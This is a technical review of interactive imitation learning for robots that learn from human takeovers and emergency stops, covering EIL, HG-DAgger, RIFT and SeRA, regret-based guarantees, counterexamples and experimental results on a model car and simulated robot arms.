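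No algorithm can promise a low loss in such a game, since some rounds may be hard for every θ. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, sets out the usual yardstick, which is regret: the learner's loss minus the loss of some alternative on the same data. Spencer and colleagues compare the learner with the best single setting of the parameters in hindsight, so the average regret after N rounds is

γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(θ_i) − min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(θ)

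An algorithm has "no regret" if it drives γ_N to zero, or below, as N grows. Follow-the-Leader is a very simple candidate. After each round, it picks the parameters that would have done best over all the rounds so far:

θ_{i+1} = argmin over θ of [ℓ_1(θ) + … + ℓ_i(θ)]

In practice this means refitting on all the data, so step 4 of the algorithm is already Follow-the-Leader.

### The theorem and its proof

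Let ε_N be the hindsight loss, the smallest average loss that any single θ achieves over the data of all N rounds:

ε_N = min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(θ)

The main theorem is that at least one of the policies θ_1, …, θ_N has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the data it generates itself.

The proof takes two steps. Write L_i for ℓ_i(θ_i), the loss of policy i on its own data.

1. The smallest of L_1, …, L_N is no larger than their average.
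2. By the definition of regret, their average equals ε_N + γ_N.

For example, suppose three policies have losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on their own data, which average 0.5. If the best single setting averages 0.3 over the same three rounds, the regret is 0.2, and the theorem guarantees a policy with a loss of at most 0.5. The last policy's loss of 0.1 is well below that bound.

The proof doesn't rely on any properties of robots, takeovers or hinge losses, so the theorem holds for any loss. Because it is so general, it is of little use until someone shows that both ε_N and γ_N are small.

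### When the regret shrinks

Follow-the-Leader's average regret falls roughly as 1/N if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give an explicit bound for a family of algorithms that includes DAgger:

γ_N ≤ (G² / 2α) · (ln N + 1) / N

Here α is the minimum curvature of the losses and G is their steepest slope.

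Spencer and colleagues rely on this fast rate, but their hinge loss doesn't qualify for it because it consists of two straight pieces and so has no curvature. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) notes that for straight-line losses, the total regret of Follow-the-Leader can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, in which case the average regret never shrinks.

An inconsistent supervisor is enough to cause this. Suppose the score is Q = θx, with a single weight θ between −1 and 1, B = 0 and a margin of 1. Round 1 has an acceptable pair with x = 0.5. Every later round has a pair with x = 1, which the supervisor's behaviour marks alternately as unacceptable and acceptable. The losses are then 1 + 0.5θ, 1 − θ, 1 + θ, 1 − θ and so on. Follow-the-Leader chooses θ = −1 for round 2, θ = 1 for round 3, and continues to alternate. Its loss is 2 in each of these rounds, while a learner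 that stayed at θ = 0 would have a loss of 1. The average regret therefore approaches 1.

Adding a penalty of (α/2)θ² to each round's loss supplies the missing curvature. With α = 1, the learner in this example moves to −0.5, 0.25, −0.17 and 0.13, and gradually settles. Ross and colleagues used such a penalty, with a strength of 0.001, in their kart-racing experiment, whereas Spencer and colleagues report none. The penalty counts as part of the loss, so it can raise ε_N. Without the margin, it will shrink the weights to zero.

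A builder can also replace the refit with online gradient descent, which takes one small step on each round's loss. Spencer and colleagues mention it as a way to avoid storing the data. Its average regret goes to zero for any convex loss if the gradients and weights stay bounded, but only at a rate of about 1/√N.

Even with strong convexity, the numbers are sobering for a project of realistic size. With G = 1 and α = 0.1, the regret bound is 0.87 after 24 rounds and 0.04 after 1,000. There is also sampling error, because ℓ_i is an average over all the runs that θ_i might produce, and the learner sees only a few of them. For DAgger with k runs per round, Ross and colleagues add a term of

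ℓ_max · √(2 ln(1/δ) / (kN))

where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Spencer and colleagues note that their own proof extends in the same way. For 24 rounds of one run each and 95% confidence, this term is half of ℓ_max. Getting it down to 5% of ℓ_max would take about 2,400 runs. The model car learned to take its corner far sooner than that, so its success is an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain.

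### The last policy may not be the good one

The theorem guarantees that at least one policy in the sequence is good. The last policy can still perform badly, as Cheng and Boots showed with a constructed example, although most people would keep it because it has learned from the most data.

The task has two steps, and the learner must use the same number x as its action in both. The first action moves the system to the state 10x, and the cost is the squared difference between that state and the second action, or 81x². The perfect choice is therefore x = 0. Suppose the learner starts at x = 1. The system goes to 10, where the expert's action is 10, so the learner switches to x = 10. Now the system goes to 100, the expert's label is 100, and the best fit to both labels is their average, 55. The next label is 550, and the learner moves to 220, the average of all three. Each new x is the best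 fit to all the labels so far, but each policy is worse than the one before.

The procedure fails to converge because the system amplifies the learner's action by a factor of 10. If the factor is below 1, the same procedure converges to zero. Cheng and Boots prove more generally that the last policy converges when a stability constant is below 1. This constant compares how strongly the policy affects the data with how sharply the loss curves. A stronger penalty on the weights adds curvature to the loss, so it can restore stability.

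The validation in step 5 is therefore part of EIL's guarantee. The theorem concerns each policy's loss on data from its own runs, so a fixed set of recordings from other policies is only a rough substitute for fresh runs. Testing each of 24 policies with ten fresh 70-step runs takes 16,800 steps, ten times as many as the training itself. Ross and colleagues point out that a policy picked at random from the sequence has the same guarantee on average. Picking at random avoids the testing but gives up the chance to pick the best policy. A sensible compromise is to store all the policies, test the last few with the supervisor watching, and go further back only if the takeover rate has risen.

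### One theorem, three versions of the method

The theorem holds for any loss, so Spencer and colleagues applied it to EIL's whole loss and to each of its parts, deriving three corollaries.

With the implicit loss alone, the guarantee is that some policy in the sequence has an implicit loss, measured on its own driving, of at most the hindsight loss plus the regret. This version needs no corrective actions, so the supervisor only has to press an emergency stop. Spencer and colleagues conclude that a learner can reach a "near-optimal policy" from such stops alone.

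Training with only the imitation loss is HG-DAgger. In this case, the corollary guarantees that some policy is close to the best available at copying the supervisor's recoveries in the states where the supervisor takes over from it, but it doesn't limit how often those takeovers occur.

When both losses are used, some policy has a low total of implicit loss plus λ times imitation loss. The appendix to the journal article also states that the regret on each part goes to zero, but this does not follow when the learner minimises the sum. Suppose λ = 1, the implicit loss is always (θ − 1)² and the imitation loss is always (θ + 1)². The learner settles at θ = 0, where each loss is 1 in every round, although θ = 1 would make the implicit loss zero and θ = −1 would make the imitation loss zero. The bound on the total does still limit each part, because neither part can be negative.

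### A fork that HG-DAgger has no reason to avoid

Spencer and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a policy trained only on corrections "may perform arbitrarily poorly" at avoiding takeovers, and the journal article includes a small constructed task to prove the point. The learner starts at a fork, s0. If it goes right, the supervisor never takes over. If it goes left, it reaches s1, where the supervisor always takes over and demonstrates the action "left". A policy is a choice of left or right in each of these two states, so there are four. Each policy pays 1 for every bad state and 1 for every wrongly copied action:

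| Action at s0 | Action at s1 | Implicit loss | Imitation loss | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 | Every run |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 | Every run |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 | Never |

The supervisor interrupts every run of the left-left policy, yet the policy's imitation loss is zero because it copies the recovery perfectly. HG-DAgger's loss therefore does not favor going right. If training starts with the left-left policy, each round adds another copy of the same corrective pair, and the policy stays the same. The regret is also zero, so the failure is compatible with the guarantee.

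Spencer and colleagues state that EIL will learn to go right, but with the hinge losses this depends on the initial score of the untried action. Suppose each state-action pair has its own score, with a threshold B = 0 and a margin of 0.1. The first takeover marks "left at s0" as unacceptable, and training raises its score to 0.1. If "right at s0" has a score of 0, the learner now goes right. But if "right" started at 0.5, left still has the lower score, and because the implicit loss is already zero, the learner keeps going left forever. The implicit column in the table penalizes a policy for being in bad states, whereas the hinge loss penalizes it only for giving them the wrong score. A small penalty on the weights fixes this case because it pulls untried scores towards 0, below the 0.1 that the bad action has to reach. Without a penalty, a builder should start all scores at or below the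 threshold.

One full demonstration from the start state would also fix HG-DAgger. The supervisor goes right at s0, which adds that state-action pair to the imitation data, so any policy that goes left there makes a copying error. The learner then goes right before any takeover.

HG-DAgger normally includes demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues first trained on 10,000 labels from ordinary driving, then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. They meant the corrections to teach the car to return to the paths in those demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues also gave HG-DAgger a full example run in their experiments. The counterexample therefore applies to a version without demonstrations, which neither team tested.

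The repair works only where the demonstrations apply. If a run can start at any of ten such forks and the supervisor has demonstrated one, HG-DAgger still has no label for the other nine unless it can generalise from the first. EIL can learn to avoid each bad turn after one interrupted run there, provided the untried score is low enough. Nine more demonstrations would also work, but someone would have to drive them. The counterexample therefore supports the claim that EIL can save human effort. The implicit signal labels the point where the learner made its mistake, using runs that the learner has to make anyway, whereas HG-DAgger needs a demonstration that happens to pass through that point.

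### What a low loss does not guarantee

The guarantee covers errors in the scores, so it can hold even when the car drives badly. Suppose a car with an emergency stop drives so badly that the supervisor stops every run within 15 steps. Every label is then "unacceptable", and a high constant score satisfies them all. The implicit loss is zero in every round, and so are the hindsight loss and the regret. The first corollary holds, but a constant score doesn't change how the car drives, so it crashes just as it did at the start.

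In this example the score is right about every pair, because the driving is unacceptable. The learner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest score, even when all 64 score above the threshold B. A builder can detect this by logging how often the chosen manoeuvre scores above B. If it often does, the learner has learned to detect bad situations but not how to get out of them.

DAgger has a firmer link between loss and performance. Ross and colleagues show that if a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states it visits, and if one wrong action followed by expert driving adds at most u to the total cost, then

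cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + u · T · ε

For a run of T = 100 steps with u = 5 and ε = 0.01, the learner's total cost is at most 5 higher than the expert's. This bound requires comparing the learner's action with the expert's in every state the learner visits. EIL is designed to work without collecting those expert actions, so the bound can't be used to convert its loss into a number of crashes or takeovers. With a margin of 1, EIL's loss does limit how many constraints the scores violate, but these violations are errors measured against labels that only approximate the good-enough region.

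The hindsight loss ε_N can also be large, which makes the theorem's guarantee very weak. This happens when no parameter setting fits all the labels. Kelly and colleagues note that a human driver has information that the learner lacks. If a supervisor takes over because of a pedestrian whom the car's features don't capture, two pairs with identical features get opposite labels. With a margin of 1, the two hinges for such pairs add up to at least 2 for any score, and a constant score of B achieves this minimum. It is therefore useful to compare the fitted loss with the loss of a constant score on the same data. If they are close, the learner has learned almost nothing from the labels, however small its regret.

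The hindsight loss can be large even when the class of policies is large enough. In Cheng and Boots's example, the perfect action x = 0 was available from the start, but the learner's own mistakes produced labels of 10, 100 and 550, and no single number fits all three.

### Learning from emergency stops alone

In 2026, Pronovost and colleagues examined the claim that emergency stops can be enough by asking which behaviours remain possible once a learner has stopped triggering them. Their supervisor only stops the robot and never gives demonstrations. The probability of a stop, φ(s, a), depends only on the current state and action. The theory allows any stochastic policy, and its sharpest results assume that at least one policy triggers no stops.

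Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates give the share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. Together, these points form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The stop rate is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the points where it is lowest form a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner or a whole side.

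The size of that face depends on the supervisor. If the optimal policy is deterministic and the supervisor stops every action that differs from it, the face is a single point, and avoiding stops is the same as solving the task. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, almost every behaviour remains possible. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two behaviours on the face. They also prove that no rule for choosing among the remaining behaviours is always right, because whenever at least two remain, some reward makes the chosen one worse than another.

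In a simulated moon landing, for example, the supervisor stops the lander when it descends too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

Pronovost and colleagues address this with a prior policy, π_0, which typically comes from behaviour cloning and has some useful knowledge of the task. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), maximises the expected sum of

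γ^t · [−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω · KL(π(s_t) ‖ π_0(s_t))]

over the steps t of a run. Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, KL measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from those of the prior, and ω sets the price of moving away. They prove that the exact solution never has a higher discounted stop rate than the prior, and that it has a lower one unless the prior was already at the minimum. As ω approaches zero, and if a stop-free policy exists, the solution avoids all stops and uses the prior's preferences to choose among the behaviours that are left. A prior that tries to land will therefore favour landing over hovering.

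In the lander simulation with a broader rule for stops, based on how much worse an action was than the optimal one, RIFT succeeded in 99% of runs. RLIF, an earlier method that learns from the stops without staying close to the prior, succeeded in 66%. RIFT also coped with supervisors who broke the assumptions. When the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that deserved a stop, RIFT still succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 20% for RLIF. Wrongful stops did more damage because they cut off the rest of the run. When the supervisor wrongly stopped 99% of otherwise successful runs, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's 59%.

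In a control experiment that shows where the knowledge of the task came from, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior only on the stop signal. This prior landed successfully in nearly half of its runs. RIFT barely improved on it, because the prior contained only what the stops had already provided.

Implementers of such a method have to be careful about how the program records a stop. Marking it as the true end of the task removes all later rewards, so the learner avoids stops above all else and abandons the prior. In a test with no penalty for stops, this marking alone made the success rate collapse. Pronovost and colleagues treat a stop as a cut in the recording and still count the estimated value of the next state. EIL doesn't have this problem because its scores don't include estimates of later rewards.

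The 2020 corollary and the 2026 theory are both correct, but they concern different things. In the corollary, "near-optimal" refers to the implicit loss, which measures whether the scores match the labels. The 2026 theory concerns the stop rate itself and whether a low stop rate means success at the task, which depends on the supervisor. A supervisor who watches only for danger will get a safe robot that may do nothing useful. One who also stopped the lander for hovering too long would rule out the lazy solution, since hovering would then lie outside what EIL calls the good-enough region.

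Pronovost and colleagues used only simulated supervisors and trained for 2.5 million steps, whereas 24 rounds on the model car come to at most 1,680 steps. EIL normally also learns about the task from the corrective actions and the initial example run. A builder who removes both and keeps only the stop button should supply a decent prior policy instead.

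## Testing what the implicit signal adds to copying the corrections

The theory gives EIL and HG-DAgger the same kind of guarantee, so only experiments can settle whether the threshold terms are worth having. The cleanest experiment trains two policies on the same recorded runs, one with EIL's full loss and the other without the threshold terms, which makes it HG-DAgger. If both use the same features, starting weights and optimiser, any difference in their driving comes from the implicit signal.

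### Designing the on-off test

With a linear score, a builder can add two versions as a check, one with only the acceptable labels and one with only the unacceptable labels. Both should be close to HG-DAgger, since the constant feature can satisfy either kind of label alone. If either version drives much better, the contrast between the labels can't be the reason, and the builder should look at the optimiser's path or the penalty on the weights.

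Fixed recordings miss part of the effect because, in use, a better learner gets into trouble less often, reaches other parts of the track and receives fewer corrections. To measure this, each method has to drive and collect its own data under the same supervisor. The results are noisier, because one lucky early run changes all the later ones, and methods trained for the same number of rounds may require different amounts of human effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, control for effort by training every method until it has received the same number of interventions.

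Both methods also have to use the same rule for ending a run. In a simulated task, *RaC* (2025) compared ending each episode after the person's correction with letting the policy carry on, as HG-DAgger does. Ending early produced larger gains as the data grew, possibly because a continued run starts from a state that the person and the policy reached together, which the policy would not reach by itself. In EIL's theory, the learner's run ends at the takeover. If an experiment ended runs early for EIL but not for HG-DAgger, the measured effect of the implicit signal would include the benefit of shorter episodes.

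The test should also count both human-controlled steps and total steps. Human-controlled steps measure how much the person drives, while total steps measure how long the person has to watch, since a supervisor can't look away while the learner drives. Failures should include takeovers as well as collisions, because an alert supervisor prevents most collisions. The test also needs a measure of motion quality to catch a policy that avoids every wall by weaving between them.

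### The simulated car

The model car, MuSHR, has a short-range laser scanner, a depth camera and a small onboard computer. It locates itself on a map made beforehand and follows a coarse reference path around a rectangular track. The path may turn sharply or pass through obstacles, so the car has to learn when to leave it. Spencer and colleagues trained the car separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn, with runs of 10 to 15 metres. The simulated car and the real one use the same manoeuvres and linear score.

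The simulated supervisor has a linear score of its own, Q_E, with weights that Spencer and colleagues tuned by hand. It takes over when the learner's manoeuvre scores above B_E and drives until the score falls below B_E again. The measure of error is

E[Q_E(s, a_L) − Q_E(s, a_E)]

where a_L is the learner's choice, a_E is the supervisor's, and the average runs over a fixed set of validation states. An error of zero means that the learner's choices are as good as the supervisor's by the supervisor's own standard.

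EIL did better than HG-DAgger, DAgger and behaviour cloning on both segments, whether Spencer and colleagues plotted the error against total steps or against steps the supervisor labelled. HG-DAgger did about as well as DAgger for the same number of total steps, but with fewer labels. The hallway was harder to learn than the corner because many of its states look alike, so the learner took longer to reach the informative ones.

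The comparison between EIL and HG-DAgger is close to the on-off test, except that each learner drove its own runs. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the gain comes largely from the implicit signal. That conclusion is reasonable for the simulation, but the setup is nearly ideal for EIL. The simulated supervisor takes over when a weighted sum of the features crosses a threshold, and EIL's threshold terms fit that kind of rule to the same features. The supervisor also never reacts late or looks away.

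The error measure also favours EIL. It uses Q_E, the same score that triggers the takeovers, so a learner that infers the supervisor's threshold from the timing is learning what the test measures. The measure doesn't count collisions or takeovers, and its validation states are not the ones the learner reaches by its own driving.

The simulation was less favorable to EIL in one respect, because the supervisor's own score contradicts most of the "unacceptable" labels. At least 14 of the 15 steps in a full pre-takeover window must have scored at or below B_E, or the supervisor would have stepped in sooner. EIL still performed better. Labeling the steps that lead to a bad state as unacceptable can evidently help even when each step was tolerable.

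### The real car

For the real car, a human supervisor replaced the hand-tuned score. The supervisor was told to intervene as consistently as possible, based on the risk of collision and on jerkiness, which Spencer and colleagues compute from the absolute rate of change of the steering angle. They report results for the right turn, which was the harder segment on the real car because errors in locating the car made it hard to clear the corner precisely.

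The step counts in the table are the number of steps needed to reach a policy that consistently avoided collisions. The other two columns describe the policies after 24 rounds.

| Method | Human-controlled steps | Total steps | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
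| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as many total steps as EIL and 28% fewer human-controlled steps. Both step totals are multiples of 70, the length of a full run, which suggests 8 runs for HG-DAgger and 16 for EIL. At roughly five steps a second, that is just under two minutes of supervision for HG-DAgger and nearly four for EIL.

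On the real car, EIL beats only behaviour cloning in both expert steps and total steps. Behaviour cloning still collided after 24 full demonstrations, and the table has no row for DAgger. Yet Spencer and colleagues write that EIL beats all the other methods on both measures and that the real car corroborates this. Their wording also grew stronger between the two papers, although the numbers stayed the same. In 2020, they concluded from this experiment that learning only from recoveries "can harm performance". In the journal version, they write that implicit feedback provides a "clear performance boost over baseline".

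EIL's advantage on the real car was smoother driving. Its jerkiness was 38% lower than HG-DAgger's and only 18% above the human driver's. HG-DAgger's car weaved, and its jerkiness was 90% above the human's. Smoothness alone is not enough, since behaviour cloning produced the smoothest driving of all but kept crashing.

HG-DAgger stayed slightly farther from obstacles than EIL, by about four centimetres on average. Both cars drove much closer to obstacles than the human did. The average does not show each car's closest approach, which matters more for safety.

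The better method therefore depends on the job. These results favour HG-DAgger for a warehouse cart that only has to stop hitting the shelves, but smoother steering may well justify another two minutes of supervision for a vehicle with passengers.

### Does learning from recoveries make a car jerky?

Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to HG-DAgger's data. A person who takes over mid-swerve has to steer hard, so a dataset of recoveries consists mostly of abrupt manoeuvres. EIL also learns from the calm driving that the supervisor didn't interrupt and from the swerves before each takeover.

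The linear score makes this explanation plausible. Copying a hard turn lowers the penalty on curvature, as in the worked example. In EIL, the threshold terms can raise that penalty, because a positive weight on curvature helps to separate the swerves from the calm driving if the swerves curve more. The behaviour cloning result also fits this explanation, since behaviour cloning learned from full demonstrations and drove the most smoothly.

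But the supervisor was supposed to intervene for jerkiness as well as danger, so weaving should have triggered more takeovers, and those would have shown the car how to drive smoothly. Yet HG-DAgger's car was still weaving after 24 rounds. Perhaps the supervisor tolerated the weaving, in which case the driving was good enough by EIL's own definition. Or perhaps the supervisor kept correcting it and the corrections didn't help, which would be much better evidence for Spencer and colleagues' explanation. The number of takeovers in the last few rounds would distinguish the two cases, but neither paper reports it.

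If the problem is a shortage of calm driving, more demonstrations could also fix it. Kelly and colleagues started their HG-DAgger with a much larger amount of ordinary driving. It drove more like a human than DAgger or behaviour cloning did, and its rates of collision and road departure fell faster and more steadily during training. So learning from corrections does not always cause weaving. A useful control would give HG-DAgger a few more smooth demonstrations. EIL used 88 more human-controlled steps than HG-DAgger before the collisions stopped, which is enough for one more full run of 70 steps.

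The evidence from the real car is also limited. It comes from one car, one corner and one supervisor whom Spencer and colleagues had trained to be very consistent, and their simulations suggest that strictness and consistency both affect the outcome. They report a single figure for each entry, with no measure of spread, so we can't tell whether the difference between 8 and 16 runs would recur. In 2020 they planned a user study, but the journal version does not include one.

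### When a robot copies its own uncorrected steps

Later experiments give a better idea of how much uncorrected steps help, though most use these steps differently from EIL. Zhu and colleagues compared EIL with HG-DAgger, but with delayed takeovers. Other researchers have compared learning from corrections alone with methods that also imitate the robot's own actions when nobody intervened.

Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, come closest to the clean test. They used five simulated robot-arm tasks, in which a simulated teacher takes over when the robot's action differs too much from the teacher's. In their offline setting, all methods train on the same recordings. The policy predicts actions in chunks of 16, and the baseline learns only from chunks in which the teacher controlled every step. Three other methods also use the robot's own actions as examples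 to copy. IWR adds all of them, Sirius leaves out those just before a takeover, and CEILing adds only those from successful runs.

These three methods have another advantage over the baseline, because they also use chunks that the teacher only partly controlled. Li and colleagues therefore include a version, StepMask, that learns from the human actions in partial chunks but never from the robot's. Their own method, SeRA, keeps the states from the uncorrected steps but replaces the robot's actions with new ones. The table gives success rates in per cent.

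| What the policy learns from | PushT | PickCan | Square | TwoArmLift | ThreePiece | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections, full chunks only | 86.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 93.3 | 91.6 |
| Corrections, with partial chunks (StepMask) | 87.5 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 94.8 |
| Also all robot actions (IWR) | 52.1 | 95.6 | 76.0 | 94.8 | 80.2 | 79.7 |
| Also robot actions, except before takeovers (Sirius) | 49.4 | 95.9 | 81.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
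| Also robot actions from successful runs (CEILing) | 72.4 | 98.7 | 85.4 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 89.3 |
| Also relabelled robot steps (SeRA) | 92.0 | 99.8 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.9 | 97.0 |

Copying the uncorrected actions mostly made the policy worse, and leaving out the steps before a takeover barely helped. On TwoArmLift, all three copying methods beat the baseline by at least seven points, but most of that gain comes from the extra human actions, since StepMask gains almost nine points there without copying any robot actions.

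Li and colleagues suggest that the robot can act poorly without triggering a takeover, so copying its actions reinforces bad habits. Their teacher tolerates small errors by design. It also checks on the robot less often as training goes on, so nobody is watching during some of the steps without a takeover.

This doesn't show that EIL's constraints would cause the same problem. An imitation loss treats an uncorrected action as the right one, whereas EIL only requires the action's score to stay below a ceiling. If the supervisor tolerates a slightly crooked line through the corridor, EIL can still learn a straighter one from the corrections. Steps the supervisor wasn't watching are a problem for both approaches, because EIL would also label them acceptable.

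Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, found that the harm can vary enormously. In their two simulated tasks, one robot opens a fridge and picks up a radio, and another puts strawberries in a bowl. A person decided when to take over and a program carried out the correction. Each method collected 25 runs per round with its own policy. The pre-takeover window was 15 frames long, the same number as in EIL but only half a second at 30 frames a second. The success rates, again in per cent, were as follows:

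| Training data | Fridge, round 1 | Fridge, round 4 | Strawberries, round 1 | Strawberries, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and corrections (HG-DAgger) | 51.6 | 90.0 | 75.6 | 92.8 |
| Everything recorded | 70.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 10.8 |
| Reweighted, without pre-takeover steps (Sirius) | 54.8 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 78.8 |

Before any corrections, the policies succeeded in 39.6% of fridge runs and 53.2% of strawberry runs. Copying everything initially put the fridge robot 19 points ahead of HG-DAgger, which caught up only in the last round. For the strawberry robot, the same procedure cut the success rate to almost zero.

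Differences in the recordings don't explain the collapse. When Ai and colleagues also trained each method on 100 runs collected with the unchanged starting policy, the strawberry robot reached 89.2% with HG-DAgger and 14.8% when trained on everything. They attribute the poor result to bad actions in the robot's own data. The fridge robot may have been less affected by such actions because it used a large model pretrained on images, language and robot data, whereas the strawberry robot's policy learned its actions from this task alone. But the tasks also differ, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

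Ai and colleagues computed their reported spreads by testing one trained policy under five sets of starting conditions, so the spreads don't include variation between training runs. That variation may be large. On the strawberry task, Sirius scored 78.8% after round 2, 37.6% after round 3 and 78.8% after round 4. The collapse from copying everything is too big and too consistent to be noise, but the two-point gap between HG-DAgger and copying everything on the fridge task could easily be noise.

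### Using uncorrected steps without copying them

SeRA shows that these recordings can still be useful. A later policy has learned from more corrections, so it may choose a better action for a state that the robot visited earlier. In round 20, for example, policies 6 to 20 each output an action for each state in run 5. If their actions for a state agree closely enough, policy 20's action becomes the new label. Any action then counts as acceptable if it is no further from the new label than the robot's original action was.

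On the Square task, relabelling improved success only with both precautions. SeRA, which uses both, succeeded in 96.3% of runs, compared with 93.3% for StepMask, which does not relabel. Success fell to 31.4% without the check for agreement, and to 59.4% with the check but with labels that the policy had to match almost exactly.

Li and colleagues also tested SeRA on a real robot that picked two tomatoes and put them in a bowl. With the same human feedback and 14 hours of training for each method, SeRA succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, StepMask in 60% and the full-chunk baseline in 40%. If SeRA and StepMask were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The same probability for SeRA and the baseline is about 2%. IWR did worst and failed every trial in which the top tomato was at the back of the plant.

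An improvement from adding uncorrected steps doesn't by itself show that the timing of takeovers matters, because those steps also record the states the robot reached. SeRA benefits from these states without treating the lack of a takeover as approval. A builder testing EIL could check whether timing matters by shuffling the acceptable and unacceptable labels among the learner's steps, keeping the number of each the same. If the policy does just as well with shuffled labels, the timing contributed nothing.

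There is less evidence about treating the steps before a takeover as examples of what to avoid. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), four people supervised simulated robot arms on two tasks with six learning methods. HG-DAgger learned to do the tasks some of the time. RLIF, which penalises the states before a takeover, failed to learn in the steps available, but so did HIL, which has no such penalty. Both use reinforcement learning, which often needs far more experience than imitation does, so their failure is weak evidence about the value of the signal.

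Q-OIL gives the learner a bonus for each human-controlled step, to encourage it to explore where people steer it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this bonus would also raise the estimated value of the steps before the takeover, and so reward the behaviour that made the person intervene. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by estimating the value of future steps separately, without the bonus. In another, more informative experiment, they removed this protection in simulation, and the success rate fell as the bonus grew. The result supports treating the lead-up to a takeover differently from the recovery, as EIL does, but it doesn't test whether a learner also needs to mark the lead-up as bad.

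## Checking how people really intervene

EIL's labels depend on people taking over exactly when the robot's behaviour becomes unacceptable. If they step in too early, too rarely, or for reasons unrelated to the robot's last few actions, the threshold terms fit the wrong boundary. An experimenter can vary these faults one at a time with a simulated supervisor, but needs recordings of real people to find out which ones are common.

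### Too strict, too patient or inconsistent

Spencer and colleagues varied the strictness of their simulated supervisor by setting its takeover threshold B_E to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They kept the supervisor's weights the same, so the error measure, which uses those weights, is comparable across the five settings. After 200 steps of driving, an intermediate threshold gave the best combination of low error and little supervisor effort.

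A strict supervisor, with a low B_E, interrupts the learner before it can make mistakes it would learn from, and has to drive much of the time. As B_E falls further, the tolerated region shrinks to nothing and the supervisor drives all the time, as in behaviour cloning. A very patient supervisor almost never takes over, so the learner gets neither corrections nor demonstrations.

Both extremes also leave the threshold terms without both acceptable and unacceptable labels to compare, because a supervisor who always takes over within 15 steps produces no acceptable labels and one who never takes over produces no unacceptable ones.

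Spencer and colleagues conclude that "less is more" if the supervisor can be patient. Such patience is easier to accept with a one-tenth-scale car than with a full-size one. The best value of B_E also doesn't transfer to people, because it is measured in units of a hand-tuned score that no human driver has.

A supervisor can also have a sensible threshold on average but apply it unevenly. Spencer and colleagues examined this in their CarRacing experiment, where the expert was a neural network trained to drive by reinforcement learning from 8 × 8 pixel images. Its scores determined both how to steer and when to take over. The scores often differed greatly between states that looked alike, so the expert let some bad driving pass and interrupted some good driving. EIL and HG-DAgger at first needed fewer samples than DAgger, but then both stopped improving.

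The trained policy also depended heavily on the starting weights and the optimiser, because the loss had no unique minimum. Contradictory labels can cause this. Suppose the learner makes the same swerve twice and the supervisor objects only once. With B = 0 and a margin of 1, the two labels together give a loss of at least 2, as in the pedestrian example, and exactly 2 for every score q of the swerve between −1 and 1. If the only alternative to the swerve has no label and scores 0, the car swerves when the optimiser stops at q = −0.5 but not when it stops at q = 0.5, although the loss is the same. Without a margin, the loss is |q|, which is lowest when q is exactly at the threshold, and many settings of the 27 weights can put it there. Consistent labels usually leave many solutions too, but with a margin, every solution with zero loss satisfies all the constraints.

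Mislabelled pairs can't fully explain the ceiling, because HG-DAgger also reached one and doesn't use acceptable or unacceptable labels. Its problem was probably the corrections, since an erratic expert fails to intervene in some states where the learner needs help, and may steer badly when it does intervene. The experiment had only one expert, so it doesn't show how much inconsistency a learner can cope with.

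### People step in when progress stalls

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded how real people intervene. Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs contain about 200,000 transitions, about 40,000 of them under human control. Participants watched two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for moving objects in three dimensions.

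Teegavarapu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a reference policy and two value functions for each task, so that they could judge the behaviour. V\*(s) estimates how good a state is, and Q\*(s, a) estimates how good it is to take action a in that state. Unlike EIL's score, these are forecasts of reward, so higher is better.

If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's action just before a takeover should have looked worse than its actions at other times. It hardly did. The ratio of its value to that of the reference policy's action was nearly the same in both cases. Takeovers differed much more clearly in recent progress, which is the change in state value over the last k steps:

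V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k})

People tended to take over after the value had levelled off or fallen for a while. The pattern held for every participant and every task.

This is a problem for EIL, whose score depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a gripper hovers above a can for 40 steps before the person loses patience and takes over. With a 15-step window, EIL labels the first 25 steps acceptable and the last 15 unacceptable, although the gripper was in nearly the same state throughout. A score based only on the current state and action can't separate the two groups. A builder can add some history to the features, such as the distance the gripper has moved in the last 20 steps.

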